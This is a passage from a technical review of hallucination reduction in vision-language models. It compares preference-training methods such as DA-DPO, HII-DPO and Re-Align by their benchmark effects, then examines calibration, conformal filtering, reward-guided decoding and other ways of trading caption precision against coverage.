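After DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B was better at conversation but worse on GQA and SEED-Bench. LLaVA-Bench scores and object coverage both rose for the two LLaVA-1.5 models and both fell for OneVision. GPT-4 may simply have scored the more detailed replies higher.

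On the other tests, the 7B model's score fell most on GQA and the 13B model's fell most on SEED-Bench, though both models were trained on the same preference pairs. These uneven losses suggest that DPO did not damage the models' vision in general, since that should have lowered both scores together.

A change in answer style could plausibly explain these scores instead. A GQA reply normally counts as correct only if it matches a short reference answer, so "The bus is red" may be marked wrong when the reference is "red". Training on preference pairs made of full sentences could teach a model to write longer replies, which would lower its GQA score and might even raise its LLaVA-Bench score. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many answers were marked wrong only because of their form, so we can't tell from their table which explanation is right.

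### The easy-pair explanation

Qiu and colleagues blame the drops in score on overfitting to easy pairs, in which the rejected response is obviously worse. They argue that the model keeps widening the reward gap on these pairs and learns too little from pairs that differ in a fine detail.

To test this, they held back 10% of the preference data and sorted it into four groups by difficulty. During DPO training, the implicit reward grew fastest for the easiest group. With DA-DPO, the difference between the easiest and hardest groups was smaller. But a model would learn easy pairs more readily in almost any training, so these results don't show that easy pairs cause the lower benchmark scores.

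DA-DPO estimates each pair's difficulty without training a new model. It uses two gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The first, c, is the difference in how well CLIP thinks they match the image. The second, m, is the difference in the log-probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns to them. A large gap marks an easy pair. The method combines the gaps into a multiplier:

$$\hat\beta=1+w_c\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right)+w_m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right)$$

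$$\mathcal L_{\text{DA-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l))\big)\big]$$

The subscripted μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each gap across the dataset. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns each gap into a number between 0 and 1. The weights w_c and w_m add up to 1 and depend on how often each model scores the chosen response higher. The multiplier is thus close to 1 for the hardest pairs and close to 2 for the easiest.

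DA-DPO gives easy pairs a larger multiplier, β̂, so the model learns them quickly and then largely stops training on them. The size of an update is proportional to β̂σ(−β̂z), where z is the reward gap that the model has learned so far. At z = 0, the easiest pairs get twice the update of the hardest. The updates are equal at z = 0.88, and at z = 2 the easiest pairs get less than a third of the update of the hardest.

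For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO recovered 87% of the loss on GQA and 84% of the loss on SEED-Bench, but none of the loss on MME perception. The main comparison isn't matched, however. The DPO model came from the developers of the BPO dataset and used β = 0.1, while DA-DPO used β = 0.2. A separate test varied β for both methods:

| β | GQA, DPO | GQA, DA-DPO | SEED-Bench, DPO | SEED-Bench, DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
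| 0.1 | 45.3 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 47.9 | 64.8 |
| 0.3 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| 0.4 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 55.4 | 62.2 |

DA-DPO has a large advantage on GQA only at β = 0.1, where ordinary DPO falls to 45.3. At the other settings, ordinary DPO scores between 56.8 and 58.9, so that fall is not typical of DPO even on this model and dataset. DA-DPO's advantage on SEED-Bench is more convincing because it appears at every β.

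It is less clear whether the advantage comes from handling easy pairs. When Qiu and colleagues deleted the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs and used ordinary DPO, GQA rose to between 53.3 and 56.3, but SEED-Bench fell to between 50.3 and 52.2. They argue that deletion also removes useful variety. That may be right, but it would mean the experiment gives little support to their diagnosis. Assigning the same DA-DPO multipliers to pairs at random would be a better test, but they didn't run it.

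SEED-Bench scores also changed sharply after small modifications. When Qiu and colleagues estimated difficulty with a larger CLIP model, the score dropped from 64.8 to 56.2. When they also replaced the second estimator, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it rose to 65.5. Overfitting can't easily explain such jumps, which again suggest that the score depends on something brittle, such as the form of the answer.

The dataset matters more than the loss function in some of these comparisons. With the much smaller VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF datasets, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by only 1.3 to 2.2 points on GQA and 1.6 to 2.6 on SEED-Bench. The larger drops with the BPO dataset could come from its content or from the longer training.

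### The HII-DPO comparison

Yang and colleagues compared more methods in February 2026, again with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their own method, HII-DPO, uses photographs in which they have masked an object but the model still tends to mention it. They train the model on accurate and false sentences that it generated about these photographs.

The comparison includes Re-Align, discussed below; TPO, which corrects responses topic by topic; and SENTINEL, a 2025 method that inspired HII-DPO's sentence-level pairs.

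| Training | HallusionBench | VQAv2 | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.86 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 31.0 |
| Re-Align | 47.62 | 71.9 | 48.0 | 28.8 |
| mDPO | 46.15 | – | 47.3 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 35.43 | 75.2 | 55.1 | 29.9 |
| TPO | 40.12 | 75.9 | 55.3 | 25.7 |
| HA-DPO | 47.74 | 77.6 | 56.7 | 30.6 |
| SENTINEL | 47.56 | 78.4 | 58.2 | 32.6 |
| HII-DPO | 47.74 | 77.8 | 58.2 | 33.8 |

Larger reductions in hallucination did not come with larger losses in general ability. On Object HalBench, SENTINEL cut the share of responses with a false object from 52.7% to 5.5%, and HII-DPO cut it to 4.0%. Re-Align reached only 36.2%, yet it had the largest loss on VQAv2 and one of the two largest on TextVQA.

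The success of SENTINEL and HII-DPO fits the view that precise preference pairs protect general ability, since both methods compare single sentences after a shared opening. Yang and colleagues tested this by also training HII-DPO on whole responses. ScienceQA accuracy rose from 66.8% before preference training to 68.6% with single sentences and 67.5% with whole responses, so the less precise pairs didn't cause a loss either.

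Yang and colleagues also explain why suppressing language priors could have a price. Let z = 1 mean that the model claims an object is present and z = 0 that it is absent. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{p(z{=}1\mid x,v)}{p(z{=}0\mid x,v)}=\log\frac{p(v\mid z{=}1,x)}{p(v\mid z{=}0,x)}+\log\frac{p(z{=}1\mid x)}{p(z{=}0\mid x)}$$

where x is the text and v the image. The first term on the right is the visual evidence and the second is the language prior. Suppose the text makes a sink ten times as likely as no sink, while the image favours its absence by four to one. The combined odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of a sink, so the model invents one. If training reduces the prior to two to one, the odds become 2 to 1 against, and the error disappears.

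The weaker prior also affects real objects. If a sink is half hidden and the visual evidence is neutral, the model's confidence that it is there falls from 91% to 67%. This could lower accuracy on questions where the image is unclear and common sense supplies the answer. HII-DPO's own results show little sign of this, though. Its MM-Vet score rose, and its largest loss in the table was 0.7 points on VQAv2.

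### Losses that contrast two images

Re-Align and mDPO add a loss that compares images instead of responses. It keeps the chosen response y_w fixed and contrasts the original image v with an altered or different image v′:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{image}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v',x)}\right)\right]$$

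This loss is meant to make the model's words depend on the picture, but Yang and colleagues argue that it also penalises true statements. If v′ is the kitchen photograph with the stove masked, training lowers the probability of the whole caption for that image, including the mentions of the kettle and mugs that are still visible. In their view, the model then writes less, avoids fine details and loses knowledge from its earlier training that helps it answer general questions.

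The first step of this argument follows from the formula, but the consequences need evidence. The most direct test shows only small losses. Yang and colleagues added image pairs to SENTINEL's training data, with the original photograph as v and the masked one as v′. The share of Object HalBench responses with a false object fell further, from 5.5% to 1.5%. VQAv2 fell by 1.4 points, ScienceQA by 1.3, TextVQA by 0.7 and MM-Vet by 0.4. Losses this small can't explain a ten-point loss on TextVQA. Yang and colleagues don't report caption length or coverage, so they haven't shown that captions became shorter.

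Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RE-ALIGN* that the image loss helped. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same preference data with and without it. Adding it raised ScienceQA from 66.3 to 68.1, TextVQA from 58.2 to 58.6 and MM-Vet from 30.9 to 32.1. Only the loss changed, so this is good evidence that contrasting images does not inevitably reduce general ability.

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPPO, another method of this kind. It uses three versions of each image, one that enlarges the regions the model attends to most for the question, the original, and one with heavy noise. Training makes a faithful answer more probable when the visual evidence is stronger. OPPO also includes ordinary DPO, gives extra weight to the words where the chosen and rejected answers differ most, and limits how far token probabilities drift.

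| Training | MMBench | MMMU | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 31.8 | 74.7 |
| DPO | 67.2 | 30.9 | 75.5 |
| mDPO | 67.8 | 31.5 | 75.9 |
| OPPO | 67.5 | 32.3 | 76.1 |

None of these changes exceeds 1.5 points, and both methods that contrast images did at least as well as DPO on all three tests. However, the object coverage results give some support to the brevity part of Yang and colleagues' account. On LLaVA-NeXT, object coverage was 61.1% before training and 61.2% after DPO, but 57.9% after mDPO and 58.0% after OPPO. On Qwen2.5-VL, it rose slightly with both methods. The image loss may therefore reduce detail in some models without reducing their ability to answer questions.

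### Conflicting scores for the same method

Re-Align's own results are very different from the reproduction. Its training pairs start with a response from GPT-4o mini. Re-Align hides words for objects, attributes and relations, then has a model fill the gaps using a similar photograph. This gives the rejected response plausible errors. The similar photograph also serves as v′ in the image loss.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TextVQA | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
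|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Xing and colleagues | 58.2 | 66.0 | 31.6 |
| Re-Align, Xing and colleagues | 58.6 | 68.1 | 32.1 |
| Untrained, Yang and colleagues | 58.2 | 66.8 | 31.0 |
| Re-Align, Yang and colleagues | 48.0 | 66.6 | 28.8 |

The two groups report similar scores for the untrained model, so their disagreement is about the trained one. Each had an interest in its result, since Xing and colleagues were presenting Re-Align and Yang and colleagues a competitor. Xing and colleagues acknowledge an alignment tax, saying their model is sometimes worse than the original on general tasks, but their tables contain no loss close to ten points on TextVQA.

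A difference in the test is a likely cause of the lower TextVQA scores for Re-Align and mDPO. Only some versions of TextVQA give the model a list of words that a text-recognition program found in the image. Zou and colleagues measured 49.3 for untrained LLaVA-1.5, which is nearly nine points below the usual 58.2 and close to the 48.0 for Re-Align and 47.3 for mDPO. If Yang and colleagues used a harder version for these two models than for the baseline, that would explain most of the apparent loss. This is conjecture, and it wouldn't explain Re-Align's 6.6-point fall on VQAv2.

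The results for RLAIF-V on HallusionBench conflict even more. Yang and colleagues' table shows a fall from 46.86 to 35.43. Zou and colleagues list question accuracy of 26.9 for RLAIF-V and 3.9 for LLaVA-1.5, which would be a large improvement, but they include RLAIF-V only for reference and warn that its score isn't directly comparable.

Part of the confusion comes from a column that Yang and colleagues label question accuracy but that probably shows overall accuracy. Question accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly, which is much harder than answering single items. Yang and colleagues' 47.62 for Re-Align matches the overall accuracy that Xing and colleagues report, while Xing and colleagues' question accuracy for the same model is just 11.2.

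If so, RLAIF-V's 35% is well below the roughly 50% that random guessing would get on yes/no questions. Even a model that couldn't use the image at all could score about 50% by guessing, so the low score is better explained by a strong bias towards one answer, susceptibility to the misleading clues, or replies without a clear "yes" or "no". Khayatan and colleagues, for example, count a reply as correct only if it explicitly contains the expected answer, so "The lines are equally long" is marked wrong when the expected answer is "no". The fall is evidence that RLAIF-V behaves worse on this test, but only weak evidence that its visual perception is worse.

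TPO's MM-Vet score fell from 31.0 to 25.7, but this report has only one measurement of that drop. MM-Vet scores also depend on the grader. Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scores about 31 in the two tests above but 38.0 in a test by Khayatan and colleagues, who used GPT-5 mini as the grader. Still, TPO also lost 2.6 points on VQAv2 and 2.9 on TextVQA, so it probably lost some general performance.

### Moving too far from the original model

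Sarkar and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that a loss on the whole response pushes the model away from its starting state and damages abilities unrelated to the error. They trained their HALVA models with a loss on phrases instead.

Suppose the correct response is "A young man in a white shirt" and the false one is "A young woman in a black dress". The first part of the loss compares "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress", and lowers the probability of each false phrase relative to the correct one. Unlike DPO, it does not act directly on the shared words "in a". The second part is a KL penalty on each token that keeps the model close to the original.

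As evidence, Sarkar and colleagues show that HA-DPO and another fine-tuning method, EOS, diverged much further from LLaVA-1.5-7B than HALVA did, and report that HALVA kept its general performance better. But HALVA's loss penalises divergence directly, and the methods used different data, so HALVA's smaller divergence doesn't prove that phrase-level credit was responsible.

How far training moves a model from its starting point does not, on its own, reliably predict how much its benchmark scores will fall. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, HA-DPO lost only 0.9 points on VQAv2, 1.5 on TextVQA and 0.4 on MM-Vet, and it gained 2.9 on ScienceQA. Staying close to the original model can also limit how much training reduces hallucination. Zou and colleagues list HALVA's share of false objects on AMBER as 6.9%, compared with 8.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and 3.0% for RLAIF-V.

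A 2026 experiment by Khayatan and colleagues supports the idea more strongly. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B twice with DPO and the data mix of Antidote, an earlier method for teaching models to reject false assumptions. One run used the original training settings, and the other used settings from their own search.

| Training | False assumptions rejected | MME perception | MME cognition | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
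| None | 5.9% | 1,493 | 299 | 38.0 |
| Antidote data, original settings | 39.9% | 1,423 | 307 | 35.3 |
| Antidote data, searched settings | 81.8% | 1,220 | 250 | 31.8 |

The second run learned the target behaviour much better, but its performance on other tasks fell far more. Since the model, loss and data mix were the same, any difference beyond chance variation between runs must come from the settings. Khayatan and colleagues didn't measure how much training changed each model, but the result is what one would expect if stronger training causes more unintended change.

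### Results on newer models

Khayatan and colleagues also trained newer models with their own method, HalluVL-DPO. It gives each pair a weight from 1 to 3, with the highest weight going to pairs whose responses clearly contrast, such as when one says an object is absent and the other assumes it is there. This weighting is nearly the opposite of DA-DPO's. The table shows results for HalluVL-DPO without the weights, beside those from the researchers' test of SENTINEL.

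| Model | Training | Captions with a false object | MME perception | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 53.0% | 1,493 | 65.5 | 38.0 |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 12.0% | 1,360 | 62.7 | 34.5 |
| | SENTINEL | 9.0% | 1,502 | 65.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 37.8% | 1,702 | 81.1 | 64.6 |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 23.4% | 1,697 | 82.2 | 65.7 |
| | SENTINEL | 36.6% | 1,684 | 82.3 | 63.4 |
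| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 28.6% | 1,704 | 85.6 | 72.4 |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 25.7% | 1,729 | 85.3 | 71.8 |
| | SENTINEL | 23.6% | 1,707 | 85.6 | 72.1 |

HalluVL-DPO lowered the scores of LLaVA-1.5 but not those of the two Qwen models. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that a stronger model generates better training responses and is more robust to fine-tuning. They also chose their training settings partly to avoid losses on other tasks, so the table shows that such losses can be avoided but doesn't show that they are rare.

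Adding the weights lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME perception score from 1,360 to 1,315, but raised ScienceQA by 0.3 points and MM-Vet by 1.1. If easy pairs were the main cause of capability regression, giving more weight to obvious contrasts should have lowered scores more consistently. But the two studies define an easy pair differently, so this is only modest evidence against Qiu and colleagues' explanation.

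SENTINEL on LLaVA-1.5 is the best-supported case of preserved general ability. Two competing groups found that its benchmark scores stayed nearly the same or improved while hallucination fell sharply. Its steady scores on Qwen2-VL are weaker evidence because it barely reduced hallucination on that model.

HII-DPO provides better evidence for newer models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Yang and colleagues cut the share of Object HalBench responses with a false object from 15.0% to 2.8%. TextVQA rose by 0.7 points, ScienceQA fell by 0.1 and MM-Vet fell by 2.2. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 14.3% to 4.2% and none of the three general scores fell. A broad loss of ability can't explain these reductions, though shorter captions could still explain part of them.

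Scores can fall with newer models too. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with DA-DPO on 50,000 BPO pairs. Its SEED-Bench score stayed at about 76, but its GQA score fell from 62.5 to 56.4 and its POPE F1 from 88.6 to 80.6. Like POPE, GQA contains yes/no questions, so a stronger bias toward yes or no could have lowered both scores. Longer answers could also have lowered the GQA score.

These results also don't cover the strongest models of 2026. Khayatan and colleagues left Qwen3-VL out of their training experiments because its much heavier post-training would make any change hard to attribute to their method. Without their training, it already rejected 81.6% of false assumptions, almost the same as the 82.8% that Qwen2-VL reached with weighted HalluVL-DPO. Such a model has less room to improve, and it is unknown whether the training would lower its scores on general benchmarks.

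Stable scores on broad tests can also hide a large loss on a narrow task. Zou and colleagues' general scores barely moved, but they also tested text reading with KIE-HVQA and TextHalu-Bench:

| Training | KIE-HVQA accuracy | TextHalu-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 64.9% |
| DPO | 29.0% | 65.2% |
| mDPO | 27.8% | 66.2% |
| OPPO | 31.6% | 66.3% |

All three methods lost at least 11.9 points on KIE-HVQA and gained slightly on TextHalu-Bench. Zou and colleagues suspect that the trained models became worse at following KIE-HVQA's long, detailed instructions, even where they could still read the text. The gains on TextHalu-Bench, which also tests reading, support this explanation over a general decline in reading ability. The image loss isn't the main cause of the drop, since ordinary DPO did almost as badly as mDPO. The drop matters to anyone who needs a model to extract details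 from documents, whether the model misreads the page or misunderstands the instructions.

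## Choosing the level of detail when the model generates

Leaving out objects that a model is uncertain about lowers the risk of error but raises the risk of omission. The right balance depends on how much each mistake would harm the reader, so the level of caution set in training suits some uses better than others. Several methods let a user or an application choose that level each time the model generates text.

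### When a claim is worth stating

Suppose a true claim is worth b to the reader, a false one costs c, and leaving the claim out is worth nothing. If the claim has probability p of being true, stating it has an expected value of pb − (1 − p)c. This is positive when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

The threshold is 50% if the harm from a false claim equals the benefit from a true one, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit.

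Suppose a model looking at the kitchen photograph gives a kettle a probability of 99%, a table 97%, a stove 85%, a shelf 70% and a refrigerator 40%. With b = 1, the two thresholds lead to these results:

| Threshold | Objects named | Expected true | Expected false | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Kettle, table, stove, shelf | 3.51 | 0.49 | 3.02 | −0.90 |
| 90% | Kettle, table | 1.96 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 1.60 |

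Each caption is better for its own use, and when errors do serious harm, the fuller caption is worse than no caption. So no single level of detail suits every reader. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about answering questions. If the instructions don't state how confident a model must be before it answers, only a model that is always correct is best in general.

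Leaving out a true fact can also do harm. If that harm is m, the threshold falls to c/(b + m + c). With b = 1, c = 9 and m = 30, the threshold is 22.5%, so a radiology report should mention a pneumothorax that is only 25% likely, preferably as a possibility.

The threshold applies to each claim, not to the description as a whole. Four claims with probabilities of 99%, 97%, 94% and 70% are 90% accurate on average, but a 90% threshold would exclude the last one. A user who asks for "90% accuracy" could mean either a threshold for each claim or an average across the caption.

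### Calibration

The rule works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for every other probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of rainy days, and a stricter one is that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

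As well as being calibrated, the probabilities have to separate true claims from false ones. If 85% of a model's claims are true and it gives every claim a probability of 85%, it is perfectly calibrated, but a 90% threshold would remove all of its claims.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) obtained a probability for each claim by asking the model that wrote it whether the claim was true, then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5 gave its true claims an average probability of 86% and its false ones 66%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, the averages were 93% and 77%.

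High probabilities for false claims don't by themselves prove poor calibration, because even a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes. Estimates from the published filtering results put the share of LLaVA-1.5's claims that were true at about two thirds and their average probability at about 79%, so the model was overconfident. For Qwen3-VL-8B, both figures were about 92%, so it met the minimal requirement for calibration, that average probability match accuracy. Its probabilities still separated true claims from false ones poorly, with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5.

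Developers can correct for poor calibration by choosing the threshold from labelled examples. In IntroConformal, the user sets a limit on the average share of false claims. A program then finds the lowest threshold that keeps this share below the limit, with a safety margin, on 400 labelled images. For a limit of 10%, the margin is 5.4 points, so no more than 4.6% of the remaining claims can be false on those images. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5 was 94%.

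On new images, the method kept the share of false claims to 5.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and 3.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but most of the claims it removed were true. Only 41% of the claims deleted from LLaVA-1.5's responses were false, and only 12% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A quarter of LLaVA-1.5's responses lost every claim, and an empty response counts as risk-free under the method. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also note that the threshold is valid only for a fixed model, so developers have to set it again after any further preference training.

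With ConfLVLM, an earlier filter, users can lose a lot of detail. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) let the user set an error allowance for each response, where a false object counts as three points and any other error as one. Without filtering, three quarters of the responses from Llama-3.2-Vision, a 2024 model, had at least ten claims. With an allowance of three points, the median response had four claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) similarly warns that such filtering often leaves text responses incomplete or unhelpful.

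### Reward-guided decoding

While filtering can only delete claims, reward-guided decoding, the sentence-by-sentence selection method that Mañas and colleagues published in August 2025, can also add correct details. Its rewards for precision and coverage come from two separate models.

The precision model is PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, fine-tuned on four-fifths of a set of about 40,000 preference pairs. The remaining fifth was held back for testing. Most of the pairs came from datasets that other researchers use for preference training. The loss combines the Bradley–Terry comparison with two terms that push the score of the chosen response towards 1 and the score of the rejected one towards 0. The model ranked 82% of the held-back pairs correctly, but only 68% of pairs from another dataset.

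The coverage model needs no new training. An object detector lists the objects it finds in the image, a language tool extracts the nouns from the caption, and a third program matches words with similar meanings. The reward is the share of detected objects that the caption mentions. The detector finds only 56% of the labelled objects in COCO photographs.

The user sets the balance by choosing w, the weight on precision, which leaves 1 − w for coverage. The program scores each candidate sentence together with the caption so far. Suppose one candidate mentions a stove, a shelf and a refrigerator and scores 0.3 for precision and 0.6 for coverage. Another mentions only the stove and scores 0.8 and 0.5. The shorter sentence scores higher overall at w = 0.5 (0.65 to 0.45), but the longer one scores higher when w is below one sixth.

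On COCO, the most cautious setting had cost about five points of coverage. The results on AMBER, again with 30 candidates per sentence, were better:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | CHAIR | Responses with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 7.6% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| w = 1 | 3.4% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| w = 0.75 | 3.2% | 17.3% | 56.7% |
| w = 0.5 | 4.4% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| w = 0.25 | 6.5% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
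| w = 0 | 14.8% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

Even the most cautious setting increased coverage here. At the least cautious end, lowering w from 0.25 to 0 raised coverage by half a point but more than doubled CHAIR, because the coverage reward does not penalize naming absent objects.

A user can't calculate the weight w from how harmful an error would be, because w isn't a probability threshold. Its effect also depends on the images. Mañas and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the number of objects the detector found, which averaged 21.4 per image on COCO and 9.9 on AMBER. The same sentence therefore adds less to the coverage score in a crowded scene, and the user has to lower w to get the same balance.

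The main drawback is that captions take longer to generate. On one A100 graphics processor, an ordinary caption took 1.35 seconds, a caption with ten candidates per sentence took 6.8 seconds, and one with 30 took 14.8 seconds. With ten candidates, the share of false mentions on COCO already fell to 5.8%. Choosing sentence by sentence is also much more efficient than writing whole captions and keeping the best, since five candidates per sentence gave fewer false mentions than 30 complete captions.

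Mañas and colleagues conclude that their method consistently surpasses preference training. Their comparison with mDPO supports this, since guided decoding at w = 0.5 had the same CHAIR on AMBER (4.4%) and 8.4 points more coverage. But they copied most of the scores for trained models from other papers, which used different or unstated decoding settings, and their table omits the strongest competitors. In the tests discussed earlier, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO both reached a lower CHAIR than guided decoding did at any weight, though with less coverage. Guided decoding therefore offers a better balance but not the lowest hallucination rate, and it needs much more computation per caption than the trained models, which write each caption just once.

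In *ScaleCap*, Xing, Huang and colleagues (2025) also use more computation to improve captions. Their system generates questions about the image and adds the answers to the caption. They report that asking more questions makes captions more accurate and more informative.

### HallE-Control and later work

An older method puts the control inside the model. In *HallE-Control* (2023), Zhai, Yang and colleagues argued that models hallucinate partly because their training captions mention objects that the vision encoder can't make out, which teaches the models to infer such objects from other words. Their control sets how far a caption may include inferred objects.

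To create training data, they ran a detector on COCO photographs and divided the labelled objects into those it found and those it missed. GPT-4 wrote one set of captions using only the detected objects. The other set consisted of existing captions that also mentioned missed objects, which the researchers put in square brackets. They then froze the model and trained a single added layer W, which changes the model's internal vector e just before it becomes a word:

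$$e'=e+\varepsilon We$$

During training, ε was −1 for captions with only detected objects and +1 for the others. When the model is in use, ε can take any value in between. These are the results for 100 images and two versions of LLaVA:

| ε | 7B: false mentions | 7B: coverage | 13B: false mentions | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 26.6% | 32.8% | 14.6% | 36.1% |
| +0.5 | 27.9% | 34.0% | 14.4% | 32.3% |
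| −0.5 | 24.9% | 35.9% | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| −1 | 20.9% | 33.9% | 6.4% | 34.4% |

The control takes effect abruptly rather than gradually. In the 13B model, almost nothing changes until ε reaches −1, when the share of false mentions drops by more than half. Coverage shows no clear trend, and captions are about a quarter to a third longer at −1 than at +1, so the improvement doesn't come from saying less.

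The 44% reduction that Zhai and colleagues highlight for the 7B model comes from a different experiment, in which they fine-tuned the model on the bracketed captions and adjusted the scoring. With the control at −1, the reduction from the original model's 25.3% is only 17%. The bracket experiment is still useful because the brackets show readers which objects are guesses, so they can apply their own threshold. The model learned to bracket objects itself, and 64% of the bracketed objects were false, compared with 17% of the others.

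*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar control on questions instead of captions, using images that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Each model had to answer from the image when told to consider only the image, and from general knowledge when told to ignore it. Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families got both answers right for 14.7% of the examples on average. Setting the value of one learned direction in the model's internal state to either of two levels, with no instruction, raised this to 37.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 52.7%.

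A random direction gave only 5.9%, so the learned one carries information about whether to rely on the image. The study doesn't show that the same control would reduce hallucination in captions or preserve their detail. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* argues that existing steering methods also change how a model writes, because the directions they use mix hallucination with other behaviour.

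### Plain instructions

The cheapest control is to ask for accuracy or brevity in the prompt. Mañas and colleagues added an instruction to focus on verifiable visual elements and avoid assumptions:

| Model and test | False mentions, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 15.1% → 13.5% | 81.3% → 80.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 7.6% → 6.7% | 49.3% → 49.4% |
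| Llama-3.2-Vision, COCO | 5.8% → 6.1% | 71.5% → 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, AMBER | 6.1% → 5.5% | 66.0% → 65.1% |

The effects are small. For Llama-3.2-Vision on COCO, the instruction also increased average caption length from 92 to 160, which helps explain why the share of captions with a false object rose from 20.5% to 25.2%. The instruction listed colours, textures, shapes and compositions to describe, which may have prompted the model to give more detail. A simpler instruction to describe only what is clearly visible had a larger effect on InstructBLIP in the KAIST experiment, but it reduced coverage by eight points.

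*Seeing or Knowing?* suggests one reason such instructions are weak. When told to consider only the image, the models favoured the answer it showed in just 45.7% of cases. When a sentence stating the same thing replaced the image, they favoured that answer in 73.9% of cases.

Prompts that produce short captions reduce hallucination more reliably. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested four prompts on three models from 2023. "Generate a caption for this image" produced shorter responses, and 26.3% of them contained a hallucination, compared with 34.0% for "Describe this image" and 45.2% for a request to restore the scene in words. The wording hardly mattered for LLaVA, whose rate stayed between 18.6% and 20.0%, but MiniGPT-4's ranged from 35.5% to 69.7%. They didn't measure how much of each image the responses covered, so the prompts may just have produced captions with less information.

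InstructBLIP is an extreme case. In Zhai and colleagues' CHAIR test, its captions averaged 2.3 words and 0.8 objects, and 1.7% of object mentions were false. In their test of detailed captions, which used different photographs and labels, its captions averaged 108 words, and 22.3% of object mentions were false. Asking for brevity can therefore be sensible when the reader needs only the main subject.

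### A setting fixed in training or chosen at use

Preference training also determines how heavily errors are penalized. The severity weights in *ClaimDiff-RL* and the adjustable weight in CuRe make this penalty explicit, but the developer sets it for all users before anyone uses the model. The same blind user may want a 90% threshold for a medicine label and a 50% threshold for a description of a park.

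A model could instead learn to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains text-only models this way. For a target p, a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p). This is the threshold rule with b = 1, so the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds p.

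Earlier attempts failed because the models ignored the target. He et al. traced this largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the responses to a question are wrong and half decline to answer, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the model can't learn to treat the two penalties differently. Their method omits the division and gradually scales down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise dominate training.

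When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the researchers' smaller model declined 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points below the target. They didn't test image descriptions, where each response contains many claims with different probabilities.

| Setting | Who chooses | Extra cost per response | Effect on the precision-coverage curve |
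|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights in training | Developer | None | Training can shift the curve, but each model stays at one point |
| Plain instruction | User | Almost none | Mostly moves along it, unpredictably |
| Threshold for filtering claims | User or application | A check of every claim | Selects a point, with coverage never above the original |
| Weight w in guided decoding | User or application | About 11 times the time with 30 candidates | w selects a point, and more candidates shift the curve |
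| Target in the prompt, after training | User | Almost none | Selects a point, so far only for text questions |

The time needed to generate a caption can determine which setting is practical. Mañas and colleagues suggest that a visually impaired person using a smartphone may want very precise descriptions without a long wait, but their most precise setting took almost 15 seconds per caption on a data-centre processor. Someone producing captions to train another model can wait longer and may accept more errors in exchange for detail.

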